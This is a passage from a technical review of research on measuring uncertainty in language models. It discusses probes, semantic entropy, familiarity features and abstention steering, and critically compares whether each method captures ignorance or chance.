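Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Grünefeld and colleagues measured uncertainty at every token of these steps in five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered school arithmetic problems (GSM8K) and small logic puzzles (ProntoQA). For each token, the researchers calculated the entropy of the forecast, the variance $p(1-p)$ for the chosen token, and an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. At each step, they also calculated similar measures for the model's eventual answer.

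They summarised each of the six series with five numbers, which were its averages over the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. From the resulting 30 numbers, a simple classifier predicted whether the final answer would be correct. Qwen-2.5 had the best AUROC, 0.807 on the arithmetic problems, but scored 0.519 on the logic puzzles, close to chance. Llama-3.1 scored 0.783 and 0.799 on the same two tasks.

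For Qwen-2.5 on arithmetic, the entropy series for the steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.788, so the other five series added little. The first 300 tokens gave an AUROC of up to 0.801, though 300 tokens may be most of the text for models that write short solutions. The classifier may also be partly detecting which problems are hard, because it compares answers to different questions. Testing it on several solutions to the same problem would show whether it can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

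Uncertainty was generally higher when the answer was wrong, and in most cases it fell less over the course of the solution. According to the paper's discussion, a steeper slope indicates a wrong answer, but its abstract and most of its detailed results indicate the opposite. A fall in entropy alone is not evidence that the model is getting closer to an answer. The models always chose their most likely token. Entropy is the average surprise over all tokens, and the most likely token has the least surprise, so excess surprise was never positive. If G. and Lindsey's equation also holds for these smaller models, with $\beta$ at or below zero, entropy should tend to fall whether or not the reasoning is sound.

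The epistemic estimates gave a stranger result. Compared with correct solutions, wrong ones generally had more epistemic uncertainty about their steps but less about their final answer. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers were closer to what the models had seen in training. Their estimate is the squared length of the gradient of a probability $p$ with respect to the weights $w$, which measures how much $p$ would change if the weights changed slightly. It can be written as

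$$\|\nabla_w\, p\|^2 = p^2\, \|\nabla_w \log p\|^2.$$

The factor $p^2$ suggests another explanation. If two answers have equally sensitive log probabilities, the estimate is 2,500 times smaller for an answer with probability 0.01 than for one with probability 0.5. A model that gave its eventual wrong answer a low probability for most of the solution could therefore appear to have little epistemic uncertainty about it. The estimate also treats every weight as equally uncertain, regardless of how much the data constrained it. Grünefeld and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate relies on approximations they cannot strictly verify.

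They also followed individual solutions. In one problem, Qwen-3 had to calculate how much more likely one event with a die was than another, when the probabilities were 50% and 25%. Its reasoning covered both the difference and the ratio. In a failed attempt, it chose the ratio and answered 200%, while the benchmark's answer was 25%. The uncertainty signal at that choice was about 2.4 times its average over the surrounding 200 tokens. But the largest peaks came at the solution's opening and at the heading for the final answer, where there was no error. "How much more likely" can reasonably mean either the difference or the ratio, so the peak at the choice may reflect ambiguity that the person asking could have cleared up.

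## Can a language model's state tell ignorance from chance?

Nobody knows the true probability of each next word in ordinary text, so studies of language models need a measurable stand-in for ignorance. It should be present when the model lacks knowledge and absent when the model is uncertain only because the text could continue in several ways. Training doesn't force a network to record its remaining ignorance, so only experiments can show whether its hidden states do. The results depend heavily on which stand-in a study uses.

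### A larger model

"Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, while "Vänern is" has many. A small language model's forecast of the next token might have 2.5 bits of entropy in both cases. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, separated such cases using a larger model from the same family. They took tokens where the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. If the larger model's entropy was below about 0.2 bits, they counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. If the larger model's entropy was also between 2 and 3 bits, they counted the small model's uncertainty as "aleatoric-like".

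They then trained linear probes on the small model's hidden states to tell the two groups apart. For the LLaMA models, the text came from Wikipedia articles created after the models' training cutoff, since a larger model that had memorised an article would be certain of words that nobody could have predicted. The entropies of small and large models are strongly correlated, so the narrow entropy band keeps a probe from succeeding based on the small model's confidence alone. The researchers also balanced the groups so that each preceding token was equally common in both.

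The table gives AUROC scores for probes trained on Wikipedia and tested on four kinds of text. The last column shows how well the small model's own entropy separated the groups on Wikipedia.

| Small and large model | Wikipedia | Code | European Parliament | Stack Exchange | Entropy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
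| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Leaving out tokens between the two groups made the task easier. When the researchers instead split all tokens at 1 bit of large-model entropy, accuracy for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell from 85% to about 75%.

The probes clearly detect something besides the spread of the forecast. I think they most likely detect whether the text has a single right continuation at that point, as it does before many dates, names and technical terms. If it does and the forecast is still spread out, the model must be ignorant. A model can learn that sentences about the largest lake in a country have fixed endings without recording how often it has read about Vänern. This would explain how information about ignorance gets into the state although the loss doesn't require it. But such a signal couldn't distinguish the two yes-or-no questions from earlier, one seen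 twice in training and the other 2,000 times, if they looked alike.

The labels are also imperfect. If an article mentions a village that was in neither model's training data, both forecasts are spread out and the small model's ignorance is labeled aleatoric-like. The larger model may also be confident but wrong, which the label misses because it depends only on that model's entropy. Or the larger model may be confident because it can infer more from the same text, such as which of several people "she" refers to, in which case the small model lacks computation rather than facts.

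Ahdritz and colleagues also devised a test that needs no larger model. They complete a copy of the prompt with one of the model's own likely next tokens, then place it before the original prompt, with a document separator between them. They repeat this for several candidate tokens and record the lowest entropy among the resulting forecasts. A large drop from the original forecast's entropy suggests that the model used the candidate as information, and so that it was ignorant. The test resembles the two-answer method in *Experts Don't Cheat*, in which a network that already knows the probabilities learns nothing from seeing one answer.

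The idea worked in a small artificial setting. A network with about 100 million parameters trained on questions whose first bit indicated whether the answer was fixed or drawn at random each time. When the prompt included an answer, the network copied it for the fixed questions and ignored it for the random ones.

With real text, Ahdritz and colleagues got AUROC scores of 0.68 to 0.71 for LLaMA 7B, and 0.61 when they paired LLaMA 30B with 65B. For three small Pythia models the scores were 0.53 or 0.54, no better than entropy alone. Removing the separator lowered the score from 0.68 to 0.56 in one comparison. Language models tend to continue repeated text whatever its subject, so copying is a noisier sign of ignorance in a model that never trained on pairs of independent answers.

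### Answers that differ in meaning

Semantic entropy, the entropy over meanings instead of strings, requires only the model itself and a way to compare its answers. Researchers sample several answers to a question and put two in the same group if each implies the other. If ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one, the semantic entropy is

$$-0.6\log_2 0.6 - 0.3\log_2 0.3 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 1.30 \text{ bits}.$$

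Sampling ten answers to every question is slow. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues trained linear probes, which they called semantic entropy probes, to predict semantic entropy from a hidden state. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) note in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* that these probes find a signal even in the state immediately after the question, before the model starts answering. According to Yin, Tang and colleagues (2026) in *KA2L*, the probes perform about as well as sampling with much less computation.

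An early signal is less surprising than it may seem, because the weights and the stored activations for the question determine the probability of every possible answer, and therefore the semantic entropy. The probes show that some of this information is easy to read at a single position. They measure predictive uncertainty about the whole answer, which mixes chance with ignorance just as next-token entropy does.

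Suppose a model gives Tbilisi and Atlanta equal odds as the capital of Georgia because the question is ambiguous, and gives two towns equal odds as a minor poet's birthplace because it hasn't learned which is right. The semantic entropy is 1 bit in both cases. It would be higher if the model were asked to name a fruit, though every answer might be correct.

Semantic entropy also misses errors that a model repeats consistently. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, point out that a model may reproduce a mistake from its training data, and that detectors based on sampling or internal signals treat this as low uncertainty by design. Such a model may have no epistemic uncertainty about the mistake, since an ideal Bayesian who trusted the same sources would make it with equal confidence.

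Yin and colleagues use semantic entropy to decide what to teach a model. They label a question "unknown" if its entropy exceeds a threshold, train a small nonlinear network to predict the label from hidden states, and then fine-tune the model on the questions the network flags as unknown. They choose the threshold that minimises the squared difference between each question's entropy and its label (1 for unknown, 0 for known). An entropy above 0.5 is closer to 1 than to 0, so the threshold comes out at about 0.5 nats for almost any dataset. With ten sampled answers, a nine-to-one split (0.33 nats) would count as known and an eight-to-two split (0.50 nats) as unknown.

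Yin and colleagues report that their method performs about as well as fine-tuning on the full dataset, with roughly half the annotation and computation. This is interesting evidence because further training should remove ignorance left by earlier training. But the method also generates new questions from the hidden states of questions labelled "unknown", which may account for some of the benefit. Comparing fine-tuning on "known" questions with fine-tuning on the same number of "unknown" ones, without any generated questions, would be a cleaner test of the labels.

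### Familiar names

A model's hidden state may also indicate whether a person or place is familiar to it. Ferrando and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such signs with sparse autoencoders, networks that express a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In Gemma 2 models, they found some directions that were active for known athletes, films, cities and songs, and others for unknown ones. Adding a direction for unknown names could make the chat model decline questions about familiar ones, and adding a direction for known names could make it invent facts about unfamiliar ones.

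*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Changing the activity of these features changed whether the model answered.

These experiments provide causal evidence that a sign of familiarity affects behaviour. Familiarity is also closely related to the ignorance that remains after training, since it depends on what the training data contained. It could in principle distinguish a subject that appeared twice from one that appeared 2,000 times, even if the model's forecasts about the two were identical.

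However, a model can recognise a name without knowing the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. They attributed the error to his name being familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, although the model couldn't recall one of his papers. A model can also answer some questions about a name it doesn't recognise, such as how many letters are in a surname it has never seen. Familiarity has no bearing on chance, so recognising a famous tennis player's name doesn't help predict who will win the coin toss before the next match.

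### Distance from a perfectly prompted model

*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (Bakman, Kang and colleagues, 2025) defines ignorance using the earlier identity for average surprise. In the paper, aleatoric uncertainty is the entropy of the true next-token distribution $P^*$, and epistemic uncertainty is the divergence between $P^*$ and the model's forecast. Epistemic uncertainty in this sense measures how wrong the forecast is, whether or not anything in the model reflects the error.

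Because $P^*$ is unknown, they replace it with the forecast of the same model after the best possible prompt. Let $h^*$ be the last hidden state with that prompt, $h$ the state without it, and $W$ the matrix that turns states into token scores. The divergence between the two forecasts is then at most

$$2\,\|W\|\,\|h^* - h\|.$$

They write $h^* - h$ as a sum of differences along meaningful directions, which they call "feature gaps". For questions about a supplied text, they propose three features: relying on the text instead of memory, understanding the text, and honesty.

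The substitution in the first step excludes much of the ignorance that the definition was meant to capture. If a model gives "head" and "tail" equal odds as the meaning of "kichwa", its forecast diverges from the truth by 1 bit. The ideal prompt is the same text for every question, so unless it happens to include the Swahili word, the prompted model will probably also give even odds. The estimated gap is then zero, because the estimate measures only the uncertainty that better instructions could remove.

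The bound is also one-sided. It guarantees that nearby states give similar forecasts, but distant states can give similar forecasts too. If $h^*$ and $h$ differ by 10 units in a direction that $W$ maps to zero, the bound is $20\,\|W\|$ and the divergence is zero.

In practice, Bakman and colleagues find the three directions by giving the model contrasting instructions, such as "be honest" and "be a liar". For the understanding direction, they compare hidden states with and without the correct answer added to the text. They measure how strongly each answer's hidden states point in each direction. They then use 256 labelled examples to fit the three weights that best predict whether the answer is correct, so the calculation no longer uses the ideal model.

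The resulting score works fairly well as an error detector. Over three models and three datasets, its average AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.72 for SAPLMA, a classifier trained directly on hidden states. Its lead was larger on a 0-to-100 measure of how much accuracy improves when the least certain answers are rejected. On that measure, feature gaps averaged 57, SAPLMA 53 and three random directions 17. Feature gaps also held up better than SAPLMA when training and test questions came from different datasets. The directions evidently carry useful information, but the experiments mostly concern models misreading a text they have been given, which is different from never having learned a fact.

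### Sampling noise in the hidden state

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, argue that a single answer may reveal little about ignorance. They split the variance of a hidden state $h_t$, reached after the model has generated $t$ tokens, over possible weights $\theta$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(h_t) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(h_t \mid \theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[h_t \mid \theta]\big).$$

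The first term, which they call aleatoric, comes from the random choice of tokens with the weights fixed. The second, which they call epistemic, comes from not knowing which weights are right. Each random token changes the state, and later steps can amplify the change, so the first term can grow as the answer gets longer. The second is small if the training data leave little doubt about the weights. Their proposition is that the first term "may dominate" the second when both conditions hold. They describe the conditions as tendencies and acknowledge that features such as layer normalisation limit the amplification.

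The argument doesn't apply to the state right after a question, because the model has not yet sampled any tokens. With fixed weights, the question fully determines that state, so the first term is zero. Semantic entropy probes can use that state. The assumption of well-determined weights is also least plausible for facts that were rare in training, where ignorance matters most.

A probe may find a sign of ignorance even if sampling noise causes most of the variance in the state. Suppose one coordinate of the state depends on the sampled wording and has a variance of 100. Another coordinate is 1 for unfamiliar questions and 0 for familiar ones. The second coordinate contributes less than 1% of the total variance, but a probe can read it perfectly.

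The name "aleatoric" is misleading here as well. A model that doesn't know a poet's birthplace will name different towns on different attempts. Because the weights stay the same, the equation puts this variation in the first term, which Wang and colleagues call aleatoric. Their own detector measures only variation of this kind. They sample ten answers from one model, collect a hidden state from each, and compute the effective rank, roughly the number of distinct directions the states occupy. Ten identical states have an effective rank of 1, and ten perpendicular states of equal length have an effective rank of 10.

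With ten answers, the method detected errors about as well as semantic entropy. Its average AUROC over four datasets was between 0.75 and 0.78 for the three models tested, within 0.006 of semantic entropy's for each model. When Wang and colleagues computed the effective rank across the layers of a single answer, the AUROC was only about 0.57. This rules out one simple summary of the state, but other readouts of a single answer do much better.

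### Wrong answers

*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) describes one such readout and concludes that linear probes can measure uncertainty. The method predicts each layer's activations from those of the layer before it, using one Bayesian linear regression fitted to questions the model answered correctly and another fitted to questions it got wrong. A further regression uses how well these predictions fit to estimate whether a new answer is correct.

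On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the researchers combined this estimate with the model's highest token probability. For Qwen3-8B, the AUROC rose from 0.650 with the probability alone to 0.829. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose only from 0.809 to 0.812. For all four models, the best version using raw hidden states came within about 0.001 of the best Bayesian version. The Bayesian treatment applies to the weights of the added regressions, not the language model's weights, so it doesn't make the result a measure of the language model's epistemic uncertainty.

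The method detects error rather than ignorance. Dakhmouche and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions to avoid ambiguity, which helps, but a model can still guess correctly or be confidently wrong. Suppose it knows half the answers and guesses at random among four options for the rest. One fifth of its correct answers will be lucky guesses, so a probe that perfectly identified which answers it knew would have an AUROC of $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$ for correctness. A probe that could also detect the lucky guesses would score higher but measure ignorance less well.

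The next table shows which cases each stand-in would count as ignorance.

| Case | Larger model is certain | Sampled meanings vary | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Name a fruit" | No | Yes | No |
| Obscure fact that only the larger model knows | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Obscure fact that neither model knows | No | Yes | Usually |
| Mistake repeated throughout the training data | Not tested, because the small model is confident | No | Yes |
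| Long multiplication that only the larger model can do | Yes | Yes | Usually |

When labels are based on errors, the groups being compared can also differ in other ways. Fonseca and colleagues studied models in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. They trained a classifier to detect false statements using measures such as the router's entropy and the similarity of the experts' outputs, along with more ordinary signals. It reached an AUROC of up to 0.91 for whole answers and 0.76 for single tokens.

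Fonseca and colleagues motivate the method partly by comparing disagreement among experts to ensemble disagreement. But each member of an ensemble makes a complete forecast, while the model adds its experts' outputs together, so two experts with very different outputs may be supplying different parts of the same answer. The training data also contain two answers to each question, one produced with the reference evidence in the prompt and one without. Answers produced without the evidence are more likely to be wrong, so the classifier could gain accuracy by detecting whether the prompt included it.

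### Unfamiliar questions

A probe for ignorance should work on questions unlike those it was trained on, since those are often the ones a model can't answer. Hager and colleagues trained probes on easy science and common-sense questions and tested them on harder ones. They scored the probes partly by the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a correct answer and the result (1 if correct, 0 if not).

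They also tried to create ignorance artificially. In one method, they altered a copy of the model to raise its loss on science questions, so that it partly unlearned the answers. In another, they switched off random parts of the copy's attention layers. They trained probes on the altered copies and applied them to the original model. They trained another set of probes on ambiguous questions. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with probes that read the state after the answer. The last row shows the score of a probe that always predicts the model's true accuracy on that test.

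| | ARC-Easy (school science) | MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | GPQA (expert-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 0.929 | 0.366 | 0.247 |
| AUROC, ordinary probe | 0.824 | 0.741 | 0.685 |
| AUROC, probe from unlearned copy | 0.818 | 0.631 | 0.532 |
| AUROC, probe from dropout copy | 0.791 | 0.708 | 0.624 |
| AUROC, probe from ambiguous questions | – | 0.559 | 0.435 |
| Brier score, ordinary probe | 0.064 | 0.423 | 0.494 |
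| Brier score, probe from dropout copy | 0.099 | 0.219 | 0.227 |
| Brier score, constant prediction | 0.066 | 0.232 | 0.186 |

The ordinary probe was badly overconfident on hard questions, though it still ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than chance. Dropout mostly corrected the overconfidence, but on GPQA the probe with dropout still did worse than a constant prediction set at the right level.

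The unlearning experiment comes closest to manipulating ignorance directly. If artificial and natural ignorance affected the hidden state in the same way, a probe trained on one should rank questions well by the other. Across three models, two hard datasets and two probe positions, unlearning improved the AUROC in only 4 of 12 cases. This counts against a single, easily transferred sign of ignorance, but unlearning may also have damaged the copy of the model in ways unlike natural ignorance.

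The results on ambiguous questions help show whether a model represents ignorance and chance differently. For probes that read the state after the answer, training on ambiguous questions lowered the AUROC in five of six comparisons. Hager and colleagues conclude that recognising ambiguity is too different from recognising a doubtful answer for one to generalise to the other. This is consistent with the model representing the two separately. But ambiguous questions also differ from science exams in subject and wording, and that alone might stop a probe from transferring. In Ahdritz and colleagues' experiments, probes transferred even from encyclopedia articles to computer code, which suggests that labels matter as much as the distance between datasets.

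### Missing evidence

A model that fails in these ways may still have information in its state that its output doesn't reveal. In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) tested models that answer questions about videos. They simulated 1,404 pairs of scenes, with the outcome clear in one version and unclear in the other. A wall might hide the outcome, or the video might end while dice were still tumbling. In others, the video stayed the same but the question became unanswerable, for example by asking about a ball of a colour that wasn't there.

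When the prompt did not mention the option of not knowing, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, but on only 49% of the unanswerable items. GPT-5 Mini abstained on 3%. When the prompt told models to answer "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, most models abstained far more often, with little change in accuracy.

The researchers trained linear probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B to separate answerable from unanswerable items. They trained each probe on one type of item and tested it on another. Across 12 combinations, the AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91 and averaged 0.79. When they limited the unanswerable items to those the model had answered anyway, the average was still 0.77. These scores are slightly inflated because the researchers used the test items to pick the best layer for each combination.

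The transfer between types helps to rule out simple visual cues. A probe trained on videos with a wall reached 0.88 on unanswerable questions about videos without one, so it can't have been detecting only the wall. However, a model may write a definite answer even when its probability is divided among several, so selecting items by the text of the answer doesn't control for output confidence. Controlling for it removed more than half of the apparent signal in Carmichael's experiments and would be useful here too.

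Pramono and colleagues then steered the model by changing its hidden states. They calculated the average difference between states for unanswerable and answerable items of one type, and added it at one layer while the model handled another type. With the prompt that allowed "I don't know", this raised abstention on answerable items from 11% to 54%. Subtracting the difference from the state on unanswerable items lowered abstention from 67% to 32%. Because adding and subtracting had opposite effects, general damage to the state is an unlikely explanation. With the ordinary prompt, adding the difference raised abstention on answerable items only from 0% to 1%, which suggests that the prompt affects whether the signal reaches the output. In LLaVA-Video-7B, however, steering worked equally well with either prompt.

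Uncertainty about a hidden outcome is ignorance about the situation, since another camera could resolve it. It does not come from a lack of training on walls or dice. When a video stops early, the uncertainty is closer to chance. Physics determines how the dice will land, but nobody could predict it from the images, so the uncertainty is aleatoric relative to what the model can see.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, hidden outcomes and videos that stop early gave nearly perpendicular directions at the layer used for steering, with a cosine of at most 0.08. The direction from hidden outcomes was more similar to those from both types of unanswerable question, with cosines of 0.19 to 0.25. Directions from hidden outcomes and their matching questions raised abstention on answerable items of other types from 11% to 75%, whereas directions from the early-ending videos and their questions raised it only to 15%.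 This is some evidence that the model represents missing evidence and unpredictable motion differently. But a probe trained on the early-ending videos recognised hidden outcomes with an AUROC of 0.88 at an earlier layer, so the two representations are not separate throughout the network.
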